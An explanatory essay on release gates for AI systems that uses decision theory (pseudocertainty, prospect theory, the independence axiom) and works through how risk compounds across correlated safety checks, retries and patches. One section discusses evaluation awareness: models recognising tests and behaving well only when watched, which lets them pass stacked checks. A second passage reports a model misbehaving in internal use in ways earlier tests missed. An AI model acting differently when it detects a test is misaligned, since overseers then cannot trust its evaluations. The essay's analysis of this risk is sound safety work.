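# Decision distortions in staged deployment and conditional safety review for AI systems

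## Release gates and the choice they frame

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps, so that a few people use it before many do. A developer might start with its own researchers, then extend access to the rest of its staff, then to selected customers, and then to everyone. Before each new stage, the system must pass a check called a gate. Drug trials and large engineering projects work in much the same way. Any plan for the next stage will be carried out only if the system passes the gate, a condition that is easy to overlook.

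### From training run to public product

A model is the trained network itself, and a system is the model together with whatever makes it usable. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives this example, uses "deployment" to mean making a model available for real-world use with its tools and interfaces. It uses "model release" to mean giving others access to the base model, either as a download or through a programming interface. Everyday usage doesn't distinguish between the two terms, which usually causes no problems.

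OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model trains and runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and training has no internet connection. In internal deployment, the model leaves the sandbox. Employees use it in their ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a big change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Public release changes the risk again, because the model gains many more users of more kinds, and some of them will try to make it do harm. Before each move, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards.

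Other developers divide the stages differently. Google may start with internal testing, move on to trusted testers outside the company and then open the system to "a small portion of our user base", as quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as access or use confined, temporarily or permanently, to the organisation that develops the system. Developers often release their most advanced systems to staff first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on that step than about public releases.

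Gates can come even earlier, during training. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The eventual aim is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The parts of a gate

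A release gate needs something to measure, a threshold to compare it with, someone to review the result, and a choice of what to do next.

*How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the tests OpenAI uses: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains the limits of each.

The threshold is the assessment result at which a developer has to respond. It might be the point at which a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Some developers treat thresholds as tripwires, so that crossing one means no release or no further development. Others, Ziosi and colleagues report, treat them as ladders, with stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Developers often leave no safety margin for errors in the assessment.

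The result then goes to a reviewer, who often works for the developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under the Anthropic policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

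The decision is whether to proceed, hold, or add safeguards and review again. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* presents it, commits signatories to specify what risk they would accept and to decide whether to proceed on that basis. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a government version called "release gate regulation", in which a regulator unconvinced by the tests could require more tests, safeguards or training.

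When OpenAI put a major training run on hold in August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company's stricter security standards had brought significant costs and delays to its research. Adding safeguards is a milder outcome than a hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability, which led to stronger safeguards for the release. So a model that fails a gate is seldom abandoned, and is usually delayed, released with stronger safeguards, or both.

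When a model clears the safety threshold, the developer still has to choose how to deploy it. Developers' safety frameworks settle only whether to deploy, as Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The developer might release the model to a few vetted users, to paying customers or to the whole world, and may have to decide before the test results are in, because contracts and computing capacity take time to arrange.

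### A limited release or a full one

Suppose a company has a model in testing and must fix its launch plan now. It can plan a limited release, which will be worth 30 if it happens. Or it can plan a full release, which has an 80% chance of being worth 45 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Either plan goes ahead only if the model passes the gate, and the chance of that is 25%. (The figures are invented, and the unit does not matter. Call it millions of dollars.)

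The decision tree first forks at the gate. With probability 75%, the model fails, nothing ships, and the company gets 0 whichever plan it had drawn up. Otherwise, the model passes and the plan takes effect. A limited release then yields 30 for certain, while a full release leads to a second fork that yields either 45 or 0.

The company can evaluate this tree from just past the gate or from the root, where it actually is. Just past the gate, it sees conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each outcome given that the model has passed. These are 100% for the 30 and 80% for the 45. At the root, it sees overall probabilities, which count every stage. The limited release pays off with probability 25%. The full release pays off with probability 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%, because both stages must succeed.

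One can compare the plans by their expected utility. A plan's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

| Plan | Chance of payoff past the gate | Expected value past the gate | Chance of payoff from the start | Expected value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release (30) | 100% | 30 | 25% | 7.5 |
| Full release (45) | 80% | 36 | 20% | 9 |

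The full release has 1.2 times the expected value of the alternative whether one compares them before or after the gate, because the gate divides both values by four.

Choosing the limited release can still be reasonable. Utility measures how much the chooser values an outcome, and it need not rise in proportion to money. A company that would struggle to survive a quarter with no income may care a great deal about the first 30 and much less about the next 15. Suppose its utility is the square root of the payoff. Past the gate, the limited release then scores 5.48 and the full release scores 0.8 × 6.71, or 5.37. From the start, the scores are 1.37 and 1.34, so the company prefers the limited release at both points. Expected utility cannot accommodate a company that picks the limited release when it imagines itself past the gate but the full release when it looks from the start, though the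 tree is the same.

The limited release is the sure option because its payoff is certain once the model has passed the gate. The full release is the risky option, which pays more if it succeeds but may fail even after the gate. Before the model passes the gate, though, the limited release still has a three-in-four chance of paying the company nothing. Treating its payoff as certain anyway is what psychologists call the pseudocertainty effect.

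### "Sure" does not mean "safe"

"Sure" describes only how much the chooser knows about an option's payoff, not whether the option is responsible. In the example, the sure option is more or less the responsible one and the risky option the reckless one, but a small change to the example could reverse this.

Suppose a model has already passed its gate in one form. The company can ship it now and collect 30 for certain, or wait some months for better safeguards. If they work, customers will trust the model with more valuable tasks and it will be worth 45, but there is a 20% chance that the safeguards fail or a rival takes the market first, leaving the company with nothing. The numbers are the same as in the first story, but shipping at once is now the sure option and waiting is the risky one. The preference for certainty that would make a manager cautious in the first story would therefore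 make the same manager hasty here.

People in the field also disagree, in good faith, about which course is safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two views. In the first, transformative AI will arrive in one jump, so developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. In the second, it will arrive through a long series of gradually better systems, and releasing each one helps developers and the public learn to handle the next. The launch of ChatGPT looked like a setback for safety to people who held the first view and a chance to learn to those who held the second. OpenAI holds the second view. Because that view also suits a company that sells access to its models, the argument for it deserves close scrutiny, though the commercial interest doesn't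 refute it.

Withholding a model also does harm in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same models. Landolt and colleagues describe a race in which the defender must find the flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Releasing a stronger model to everyone helps both sides but leaves the defender with more steps, and an embargo keeps both sides on the older model. Giving only defenders early access works better than either, and the best head start balances that benefit against the harm from delaying the public release. The capability figures come from a panel of language models rather than from measurement, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. Still, the result suggests that who gets access first may matter as much as how many people get it.

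### Why anyone would release in stages

The company in the example had to choose one plan and stick to it. Suppose instead that it can begin with a limited release, watch what happens and then decide whether to expand. Assume, generously, that the trial takes no money or time and always reveals whether a full release would succeed. Once the model has passed the gate, there is an 80% chance that the company will learn it should expand and get 45, and a 20% chance that it will learn it should not and keep its 30. The expected value is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42, compared with 36 for the best plan without the trial. The difference of 6 is the value of the information, and the most the company should give up for the trial at that point, in money or delay. Before the gate, the same advantage is worth a quarter of that, 1.5.

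So far, a failed full release has had a payoff of 0, but bad releases do damage. If the payoff is −100 instead, then without a trial the expected value of a full release drops from 36 to 16, and the limited release becomes the better plan at 30. The plan with a trial stays at 42 because the company never goes ahead with a full release that would fail. The trial's information is now worth 12, the difference between 42 and 30.

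All of that value comes from the right to act on what the trial reveals, so a trial is worth nothing if the company will expand regardless of the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) works this out for companies that adopt AI rather than those that release it, but the same logic applies to both. In its model, a pilot is worth its discounted later payoff minus its cost, and the later payoff can't fall below zero because the company can walk away. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for a trial. For example, suppose a project has equal chances of gaining 20 or losing 10. A company that must go through with it expects 5, while one that can stop expects 10. If the possible outcomes are instead a gain of 40 or a loss of 30, the committed company still expects 5, but the one that can stop expects 20. Tewari also cites a warning from the management literature that a sequence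 of steps is an option in this sense only if the right to stop is credible, the possible loss is limited, and there is a real decision to make later.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the harm an AI product does to bystanders grows in proportion to its users, while the chance of learning something grows faster at first. If κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, a trial with µ users succeeds with probability (µ/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. A trial with κ/100 users therefore causes a hundredth of the harm of a trial with κ users, but has a 10% chance of being informative if α is 0.5, and a 63% chance if α is 0.1. Nobody has measured α for AI systems, and a small trial could easily miss a harm that affects one user in ten million. The argument also requires that the developer can withdraw the product, which is possible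 for an online service but not for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of the whole sequence. The company gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that works on its own for long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the tests at the earlier gate had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Pausing was probably least disruptive at this stage, because no outside customers relied on the model. The account is the company's own, and one success does not show how often small trials catch such problems.

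## What consistent choice across stages requires

A few lines of algebra show why expected utility cannot fit a company whose preference between releases depends on whether it considers them before or after the safety review.

Let q be the chance of passing the gate and u the company's utility function, whatever its shape. The limited release pays 30 with probability q and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is q·u(30) + (1 − q)·u(0). The full release pays 45 with probability 0.8q, so its expected utility is 0.8q·u(45) + (1 − 0.8q)·u(0). Subtracting and collecting terms gives:

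full − limited = q × [0.8·u(45) + 0.2·u(0) − u(30)]

The bracket is the difference between the two plans for a company already past the gate, and it doesn't depend on q. Multiplying it by a positive number can shrink it but can't change its sign. A company that prefers the limited release when q is 100% must therefore prefer it at any chance above zero, including 25% and 1%.

### The independence axiom

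The general rule behind this result is the independence axiom. For any gambles P, Q and R, and any probability α between 0 and 1, someone who obeys the axiom prefers P to Q if and only if they prefer "P with probability α, otherwise R" to "Q with probability α, otherwise R". In the release example, P and Q are the two releases, α is the 25% chance of passing, and R is shipping nothing. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) credits the axiom to the economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1952.

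Besides independence, expected utility needs only two axioms, which are set out in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002). The chooser must be able to rank all gambles without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. And no outcome may be so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Someone who accepts both axioms but departs from expected utility is therefore rejecting independence.

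The gate cancels only if R is the same for both plans. Suppose the company must reserve computing capacity early for a full release, and loses 3 if the model fails. The full release is then worth 9 − 0.75 × 3 = 6.75 at the start, less than the limited release's 7.5, although it is still worth more once the model passes the gate (36 against 30). A company that maximises expected value would plan the limited release and, if the model passed, wish it had planned the full one. This reversal is not inconsistent, because the company loses more from failing the gate if it has planned a full release.

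### Four principles of dynamic choice

People who reverse their choice even though R is the same show the common ratio effect. They prefer the sure gain, but switch to the gamble when both chances of winning fall by the same factor. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used four principles of dynamic choice to sort the possible explanations. The principles connect two situations that a release committee might face. In the first, the model has already passed, and the committee picks between a certain 30 and an 80% chance of 45. In the second, there are no stages, and the committee picks between a 25% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 45.

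Separability means that past events and unreachable branches do not matter. A committee whose model has just passed a gate with a 25% pass rate should choose as it would if there had never been a gate. It should also ignore the months already spent on the model and what it would have done if the model had failed. The committee can still use evidence from the gate without violating separability. For example, a narrow pass may be a good reason to lower the 80%.

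People who have survived one risk might break this principle by becoming either more cautious or more willing to gamble. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) describes a "don't push your luck" attitude, in which someone who has just survived one risk becomes wary of taking another. It also describes a reference point that adjusts slowly, so that someone who started out expecting little may still see a modest sure payoff as a pleasant surprise and feel able to gamble with it. The paper's experiment used the same probabilities as the release example, with prizes of £8 and £14, and found no sign that surviving a risk changed the choice.

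Under timing independence, a choice fixed before a chance event matches the choice made after it. If the committee signs a launch plan in January for a model that faces its gate in June, it should sign the plan it would pick in June if the model passed, assuming it learns nothing else in between. That assumption is strong in AI, where a rival's release or a new kind of attack can come within five months. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999) found that students would pay less for a gamble when they had to fix their plan in advance. But Hey and Paradiso point out that a person can dislike planning ahead and still choose the same option either way.

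Frame independence requires the committee to make the same choice however the decision is worded. A memo might contain the question "If the model passes, which release do we want?" or it might describe two complete plans, each starting with the gate and ending in a payoff. Both versions have the same decision tree, moment of decision and payoffs.

The last step is the reduction of compound lotteries, which treats a multi-stage gamble as equal in value to the one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. A committee that accepts reduction can replace the whole tree with two numbers per plan without losing anything relevant to its choice.

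A committee that reverses its preference between the first situation and the second must have broken at least one of the four principles, and the theories of choice differ on which.

### How prospect theory weighs a gate

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose rather than how they should. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways that matter here. The theory assumes that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their current position, and that they weight each outcome by a distorted version of its probability.

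For a plan with a single possible gain x at probability p, the score is w(p) × v(x). Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 revision changed how the theory handles gambles with several payoffs, but for plans as simple as these the formula is the same. With the median parameters from 1992, the two functions are:

v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

The value function is only slightly curved. It makes 45 worth 1.43 times as much as 30, rather than the proportional 1.5 times. The weighting function is much more curved. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, raises small probabilities, and lowers moderate and large ones, so an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.607. Reducing an option's probability from 100% to 80% therefore reduces its weight by 39%. Reducing it from 25% to 20% is the same proportional cut in probability, but the weight falls by only about 10%, from 0.291 to 0.261.

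| Chance of passing the gate | Score of limited release (30) | Score of full release (45) | Full as a multiple of limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as if 100% | 1 × 19.9 = 19.9 | 0.607 × 28.5 = 17.3 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.291 × 19.9 = 5.8 | 0.261 × 28.5 = 7.4 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 0.793 × 19.9 = 15.8 | 0.576 × 28.5 = 16.4 | 1.04 |

A committee that ignores the gate should choose the limited release, and one that takes a 25% gate into account should choose the full release. Without the distorted weights, the full release would score 1.14 times as much as the limited one (0.8 × 1.43) at every gate, so the weighting function alone causes the reversal.

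The 95% row is surprising because most people would round such a gate up to certainty, yet including its chance of failure is enough to reverse the predicted choice. The 5% chance of failure means the limited release is no longer a sure thing, which reduces its weight by a fifth. With these parameters, the two plans tie when the chance of passing is about 97%.

The reversal at 95% is fragile, however. It would disappear if the exponent in the value function were below about 0.79 instead of 0.88, while the reversal at 25% would persist until the exponent fell to about 0.27. The parameter values used here are also medians, and individuals differ, so it would be a mistake to tell a real committee that its tipping point is 97%.

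The calculation shows what happens if people drop the gate, and prospect theory offers a reason why they would. Before evaluating options, people simplify them, and one way to do this is to cancel whatever the options share. Both releases share the gate, so people drop it from the comparison. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect. It leads to the pseudocertainty effect, because the limited release then gets the full weight of certainty.

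A company that maximises expected utility can drop the gate from the comparison without changing its choice, because q factors out. Dropping the gate becomes a problem when the chooser also gives certainty extra weight.

### When the certain outcome is a loss

People give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, so a sure gain looks better and a sure loss looks worse. A team that imagines it has already passed a gate is therefore likely to prefer the safe option when choosing between gains and the gamble when choosing between losses.

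Suppose an outside test has a 25% chance of finding a fault in a model, and the team must write down now what it will do if it does. A proper repair delays the launch and costs 30 for certain. A quick fix has a 20% chance of working, in which case it costs nothing. If it fails, the team must withdraw the product and repair it anyway, at a cost of 45. If the test finds a fault, the expected cost is 30 for the proper repair and 36 for the quick fix.

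In the 1992 version, the value of a loss is −2.25 × (size of the loss)^0.88. The factor of 2.25 reflects that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but it applies to both options here and cancels. The weighting parameter is 0.69 for losses, which is slightly closer to undistorted probability than the 0.61 for gains. If the team considers only the case where the test has found a fault, the quick fix is 0.96 times as bad as the delay, so the theory predicts that the team will gamble on the quick fix. Evaluated from the start, the delay carries a 25% chance of losing 30 and the quick fix a 20% chance of losing 45. The quick fix is then 1.25 times as bad, so the theory predicts that the team will plan for the delay.

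So a contingency plan drafted under the heading "if we find a fault" is liable to contain the quick fix, even though that fix has the higher expected cost and the people drafting the plan would reject it if they saw the overall figures. This is a prediction from the formulas, not an observation of AI developers.

The prediction also depends on what the team counts as a loss, which prospect theory doesn't specify. If the team has treated the announced launch date as certain, a delay is a loss. If its reference point is that the model might never ship, a delayed launch is a gain, and certainty makes it more attractive. Two managers on the same team could have different reference points. Applying the theory to a release decision requires finding out the reference point first, which is much harder than computing the weights.

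### Hammond's case for independence

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over the separate question of whether a rational planner *should* obey independence. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, tried to derive the axiom from less controversial assumptions about how a sensible person behaves in decision trees.

Hammond's *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) sets out three requirements for a decision rule. The rule must apply to every finite decision tree. It must be consistent, selecting the same move at a given point whether that point is treated as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one. It must also be consequentialist in the special sense that, if two trees make the same probability distributions over outcomes available, it leads to the same distributions in both, however the branches are arranged.

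The company's choice shows how these conditions imply independence. In one tree, the gate comes first, and the company picks a release only if the model passes. In the other, it picks at the start between a 25% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 45. Both trees offer the same overall probabilities, so consequentialism requires the same choice in both. Consistency requires a company that has passed the gate to choose as if its tree started there. Its choice between a certain 30 and an 80% chance of 45 must therefore match its choice between a 25% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 45. The same reasoning works for any other numbers.

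This still falls short of expected utility. Suppose a committee ranks plans by their chance of avoiding a catastrophe and uses revenue only to break ties. Its ranking satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it, because no amount of revenue can make up for even the smallest increase in risk. Hammond excludes such rankings by also requiring continuity, which roughly means that choices must not jump when probabilities change by tiny amounts. A safety committee might reasonably hesitate to accept continuity.

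Hammond's 2022 paper bases the argument on regret instead. A chooser should avoid consequences they could have predicted they would regret, and Hammond proves that they can do this in all decision trees only if their preferences satisfy independence and some related conditions. The paper borrows an example from Leonard Savage, a statistician who had found that his own preferences violated independence. In it, a car costs $2,134.56, and adding a radio would raise the price to $2,228.41. The buyer nearly agrees, since the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if the car were already his, and sees that he wouldn't. Savage concluded that the buyer had made an error, and that he himself had made a similar one.

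### Machina and McClennen's reply

Etchart-Vincent summarizes the dispute in a theorem. If someone has an orderly, continuous ranking of gambles and accepts reduction and separability, they will keep to their plans in every decision tree if and only if they obey independence. Hammond takes this as a reason not to reject independence. One can equally reject independence and give up another of these conditions, as Machina (1989) does with separability in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

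Machina's best-known example is a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift outright. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Most people would say she is right, but her refusal violates separability because it depends on a branch that can no longer happen.

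A company that reasoned like this would judge its options after the gate by the overall lotteries they were part of at the start. If it planned the full release because it preferred a 20% chance of 45 to a 25% chance of 30, it would still want the full release after the model passed and wouldn't be tempted to switch.

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, based on what he calls resolute choice. Suppose a company with the reversing preferences chooses a plan in January. A myopic company plans the full release, passes the gate in June, then prefers the limited release and switches. It might pay one fee in January to move from limited to full and another in June to move back, losing both fees and ending with the plan it started with. A sophisticated company foresees the switch. It either plans the limited release from the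 start, even though it ranks that plan lower in January, or spends money to commit itself to the full release. A resolute company plans the full release and carries it out, so it pays no fees and gets the plan it ranked first.

Etchart-Vincent doubts that the threat of losing fees is serious in practice, since people notice when someone is exploiting them, and competition between exploiters would push the fees towards zero. It is harder to say whether a person, let alone a company, can be resolute. In June the company prefers the limited release, and its only reason not to choose it is a decision it remembers making in January. McClennen argues that a person's earlier and later selves both gain from a habit of cooperation. In a company, though, the earlier and later decisions may be made by different people with different bonuses, and the second group could easily decline to cooperate.

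Machina's proposal has not described people's behaviour well. The experiments that Etchart-Vincent reviewed suggested that people mostly respect separability and fail to keep to their plans, and the later £8 and £14 experiment also found that people respected separability. The proposal can still be defended as a claim about what is permissible.

Much then depends on whether people can care about a risk they have already survived. Hammond would include such concerns in the description of the outcome, so that "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" is a different consequence from "Abigail gets the gift". Once the tree includes that difference, the mother no longer violates anything. *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defends preferences like hers by arguing that people may value chances in themselves, so that half a chance of a good can be worth more than half of the good. Both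 responses suit cases of fairness, but they apply much less well to the company, because 30 million earned after a risky gate buys exactly what 30 million earned without one would buy. Hammond has the stronger argument for commercial payoffs of this sort, though his opponents have shown that consistency alone doesn't force anyone to accept independence.

### Why pseudocertainty is harder to defend

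The certainty effect, the extra weight that people give to an outcome because it is certain, has credible defenders. Suppose a company prefers a certain 30 to an 80% chance of 45, but prefers a 20% chance of 45 to a 25% chance of 30. The two choices differ because only the first offers a guarantee, which would let the company sign contracts and spare it the disappointment of losing something it could have had. One can understand why the company values a guarantee and still think it values it too much.

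No such difference underlies the pseudocertainty effect. Suppose the committee that must fix its launch plan before the gate could receive either of two memos about the same model. One reads, "If the model passes, the limited release earns 30 for certain." The other reads, "The limited release has a 25% chance of earning 30." Both are true, and they describe the same payoff. If the committee would plan the limited release after reading the first memo but the full release after reading the second, its decision depends on the memo's wording. A guarantee would be worth something to the company, but the limited release doesn't provide one before the gate.

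Neither side of the debate over independence supports choosing different plans under the two descriptions. Hammond would have the committee choose the same plan under both, and so would Machina and McClennen, whose planners start from the overall probabilities and then keep to the plan. The most promising defence is to reject reduction, but this fails here because the gate and the launch happen in the same order on the same dates whichever memo the committee reads. Some theorists reject reduction and hold that a gamble resolved in two stages is different from one resolved all at once. Someone might, for instance, prefer to get bad news early, which could justify different choices when the stages themselves differ.

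## How risk adds up across several safety checks

The examples so far have treated a pass as proof that a model is safe. Real gates sometimes pass unsafe models, so a committee could value its options correctly and still choose badly if it misjudges how much risk remains after a pass.

Suppose 10% of the models that reach a gate are dangerous, and the gate stops 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 20 of those get through. Of the 900 safe models, 855 get through. So 20 of the 875 models that pass, or 2.3%, are dangerous.

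This 2.3% is the chance that a model that has passed the gate is dangerous, while the gate's 20% miss rate is the chance that a dangerous model passes. The two are easy to confuse, but only the 2.3% depends on how many models were dangerous to begin with. If 1% were, it would fall to 0.2%, and if half were, it would rise to 17%. In every case, a pass divides the odds of danger by 4.75, because a safe model is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one (95% against 20%). A developer can estimate the miss rate by building models with known faults and counting how many the gate stops, but any figure for the starting share is much closer to a guess.

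### Gates with the same blind spots

If a second gate has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, it stops 16 of the 20 dangerous models that passed the first gate. It also stops about 43 safe models, which leaves 4 dangerous models among 816, or 0.5%. If the second gate misses exactly the same dangerous models as the first, all 20 pass again. The dangerous share is then 2.4%, slightly higher than after one gate, because the second gate has removed only safe models.

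Most pairs of gates probably fall in between, because some dangerous models are harder to catch than others. Suppose 75 of the 100 dangerous models have obvious faults, and each gate stops 96% of these models. The other 25 have well-hidden faults, and each gate stops only 32% of them. Each gate alone still stops 80 of the 100. But 17 of the 20 that get past the first gate have hidden faults, so a second gate stops only about 8 of the 20.

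| Gates passed | Danger if gates are independent | Danger if some faults are harder for every gate | Danger if gates have identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The gap between the risk from independent failures and the risk from correlated failures widens as checks are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as one safeguard would fail alone.

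Dung and Mai then examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods for making AI systems behave well. The methods that are cheapest to apply, such as training on human ratings or on ratings from another AI system, shared almost all their weaknesses. This was a theoretical exercise about training methods, so it doesn't show how correlated two particular release gates are. But Dung and Mai also conclude that a less reliable check can be worth more if it fails under different conditions, and this applies to release gates too. In the example above, a second gate that independently stops only half of the dangerous models reduces the danger to 1.2%, while the 80% gate that struggles with the same hidden faults reduces it only to 1.4%.

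A committee may well prefer redundant checks to independent ones, even when the independent ones are more informative. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people are more confident in predictions based on redundant information, because redundant information tends to agree. Predictions from equally good but independent information are usually more accurate. Two evaluations that one team built from similar prompts will often agree, and a committee could take that agreement as confirmation.

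### When models recognise a test

Two safety checks can cover different subjects, such as hacking and deception, and still fail together if a model can tell that both are tests. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass any number of these checks. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation seemed to serve a practical need. A model's score was how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three companies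 scored highest in its family. Those newest models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, already have successors, which may well score higher.

These scores come from asking the models directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. Still, models seem to detect the difference between tests and real use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, using only each model's internal activity.

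It is much less clear how often recognition changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of the time Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. But Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did next, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In other experiments, however, altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed safety-relevant behaviour. Recognition might even make a model look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake.

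*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Li and colleagues suggest a milder response, publishing each test's result with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A committee could then see whether its gates share this weakness. If dangerous models get through because they recognise tests, adding another equally recognisable gate puts the company in the situation shown in the last column of the table.

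### Retries and patches

When a company retries a failed test, a model needs to pass only once, whereas several gates require it to pass every one. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each attempt, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five independent attempts in a row and a 67% chance of passing at least once. Nearly every safe model also passes within five attempts. About 7% of the models that eventually pass are dangerous, which is not much better than the 10% before any testing.

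Independence between test results makes extra gates more valuable, but it also makes retries more harmful. If a model fails for the same reason every time, repeating the test adds no risk. With the mix of obvious and hidden faults above, 39 of the 100 dangerous models would pass within five attempts, compared with 67 if the attempts were independent. But AI evaluations do contain a fair amount of chance. Ziosi and colleagues note that results can be highly sensitive to small differences in how testers word a prompt or set up the test.

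When a model fails a safety test, developers patch it and test it again. Standard risk management recommends this cycle of assessing the risk, adding safeguards if it is too high, and reassessing until it is acceptable. But a patch can correct the failures that the test found without correcting the underlying fault. For example, a developer might train a model to handle the kinds of request it mishandled without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Retesting after such a patch is like rerunning the test without one, because it gives a model with the same fault another chance to pass.

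Unlike a retry, a patch can make a dangerous model safe. Suppose the company patches all 125 models that the gate stopped, 80 of them dangerous and 45 safe, and tests each once more. The share of dangerous models among those that eventually pass is 3.9% if the patches fix none of the 80, 2.9% if they fix half, and 2.0% if they fix all of them. The patches must fix about 84% of the 80 to match the 2.3% from a single test. The 20 dangerous models that passed the first time remain even if every patch works, because the company had no reason to patch them.

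A patch can also be worse than a retry, because a retry leaves a dangerous model's chance of passing at 20%, while a patch designed around a known test can raise it. If the patches fix half of the dangerous models and give the rest a 60% chance of passing, the danger comes to 4.5%. Retesting on new material would reduce the advantage of designing a patch around the test, and statistical stopping rules limit the damage from repeated testing.

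A long record of successful patches may be less reassuring than it looks. One reply to *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an online dialogue about AI risk, points out that a team that has noticed and fixed one problem after another has shown that it can react, but it didn't prevent any of those problems, so its record is poor evidence that it will prevent the next.

### How people judge chains of events

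All of this assumes that somebody does the multiplication. People who judge a chain of events by feel make a fairly predictable error. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with three bets:

- drawing a red marble once from a bag that is half red, which has a 50% chance
- drawing red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, which has a 48% chance
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance

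Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the less likely event both times. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) found the same pattern in choices between similar gambles. People judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimate the chance that everything in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one thing will.

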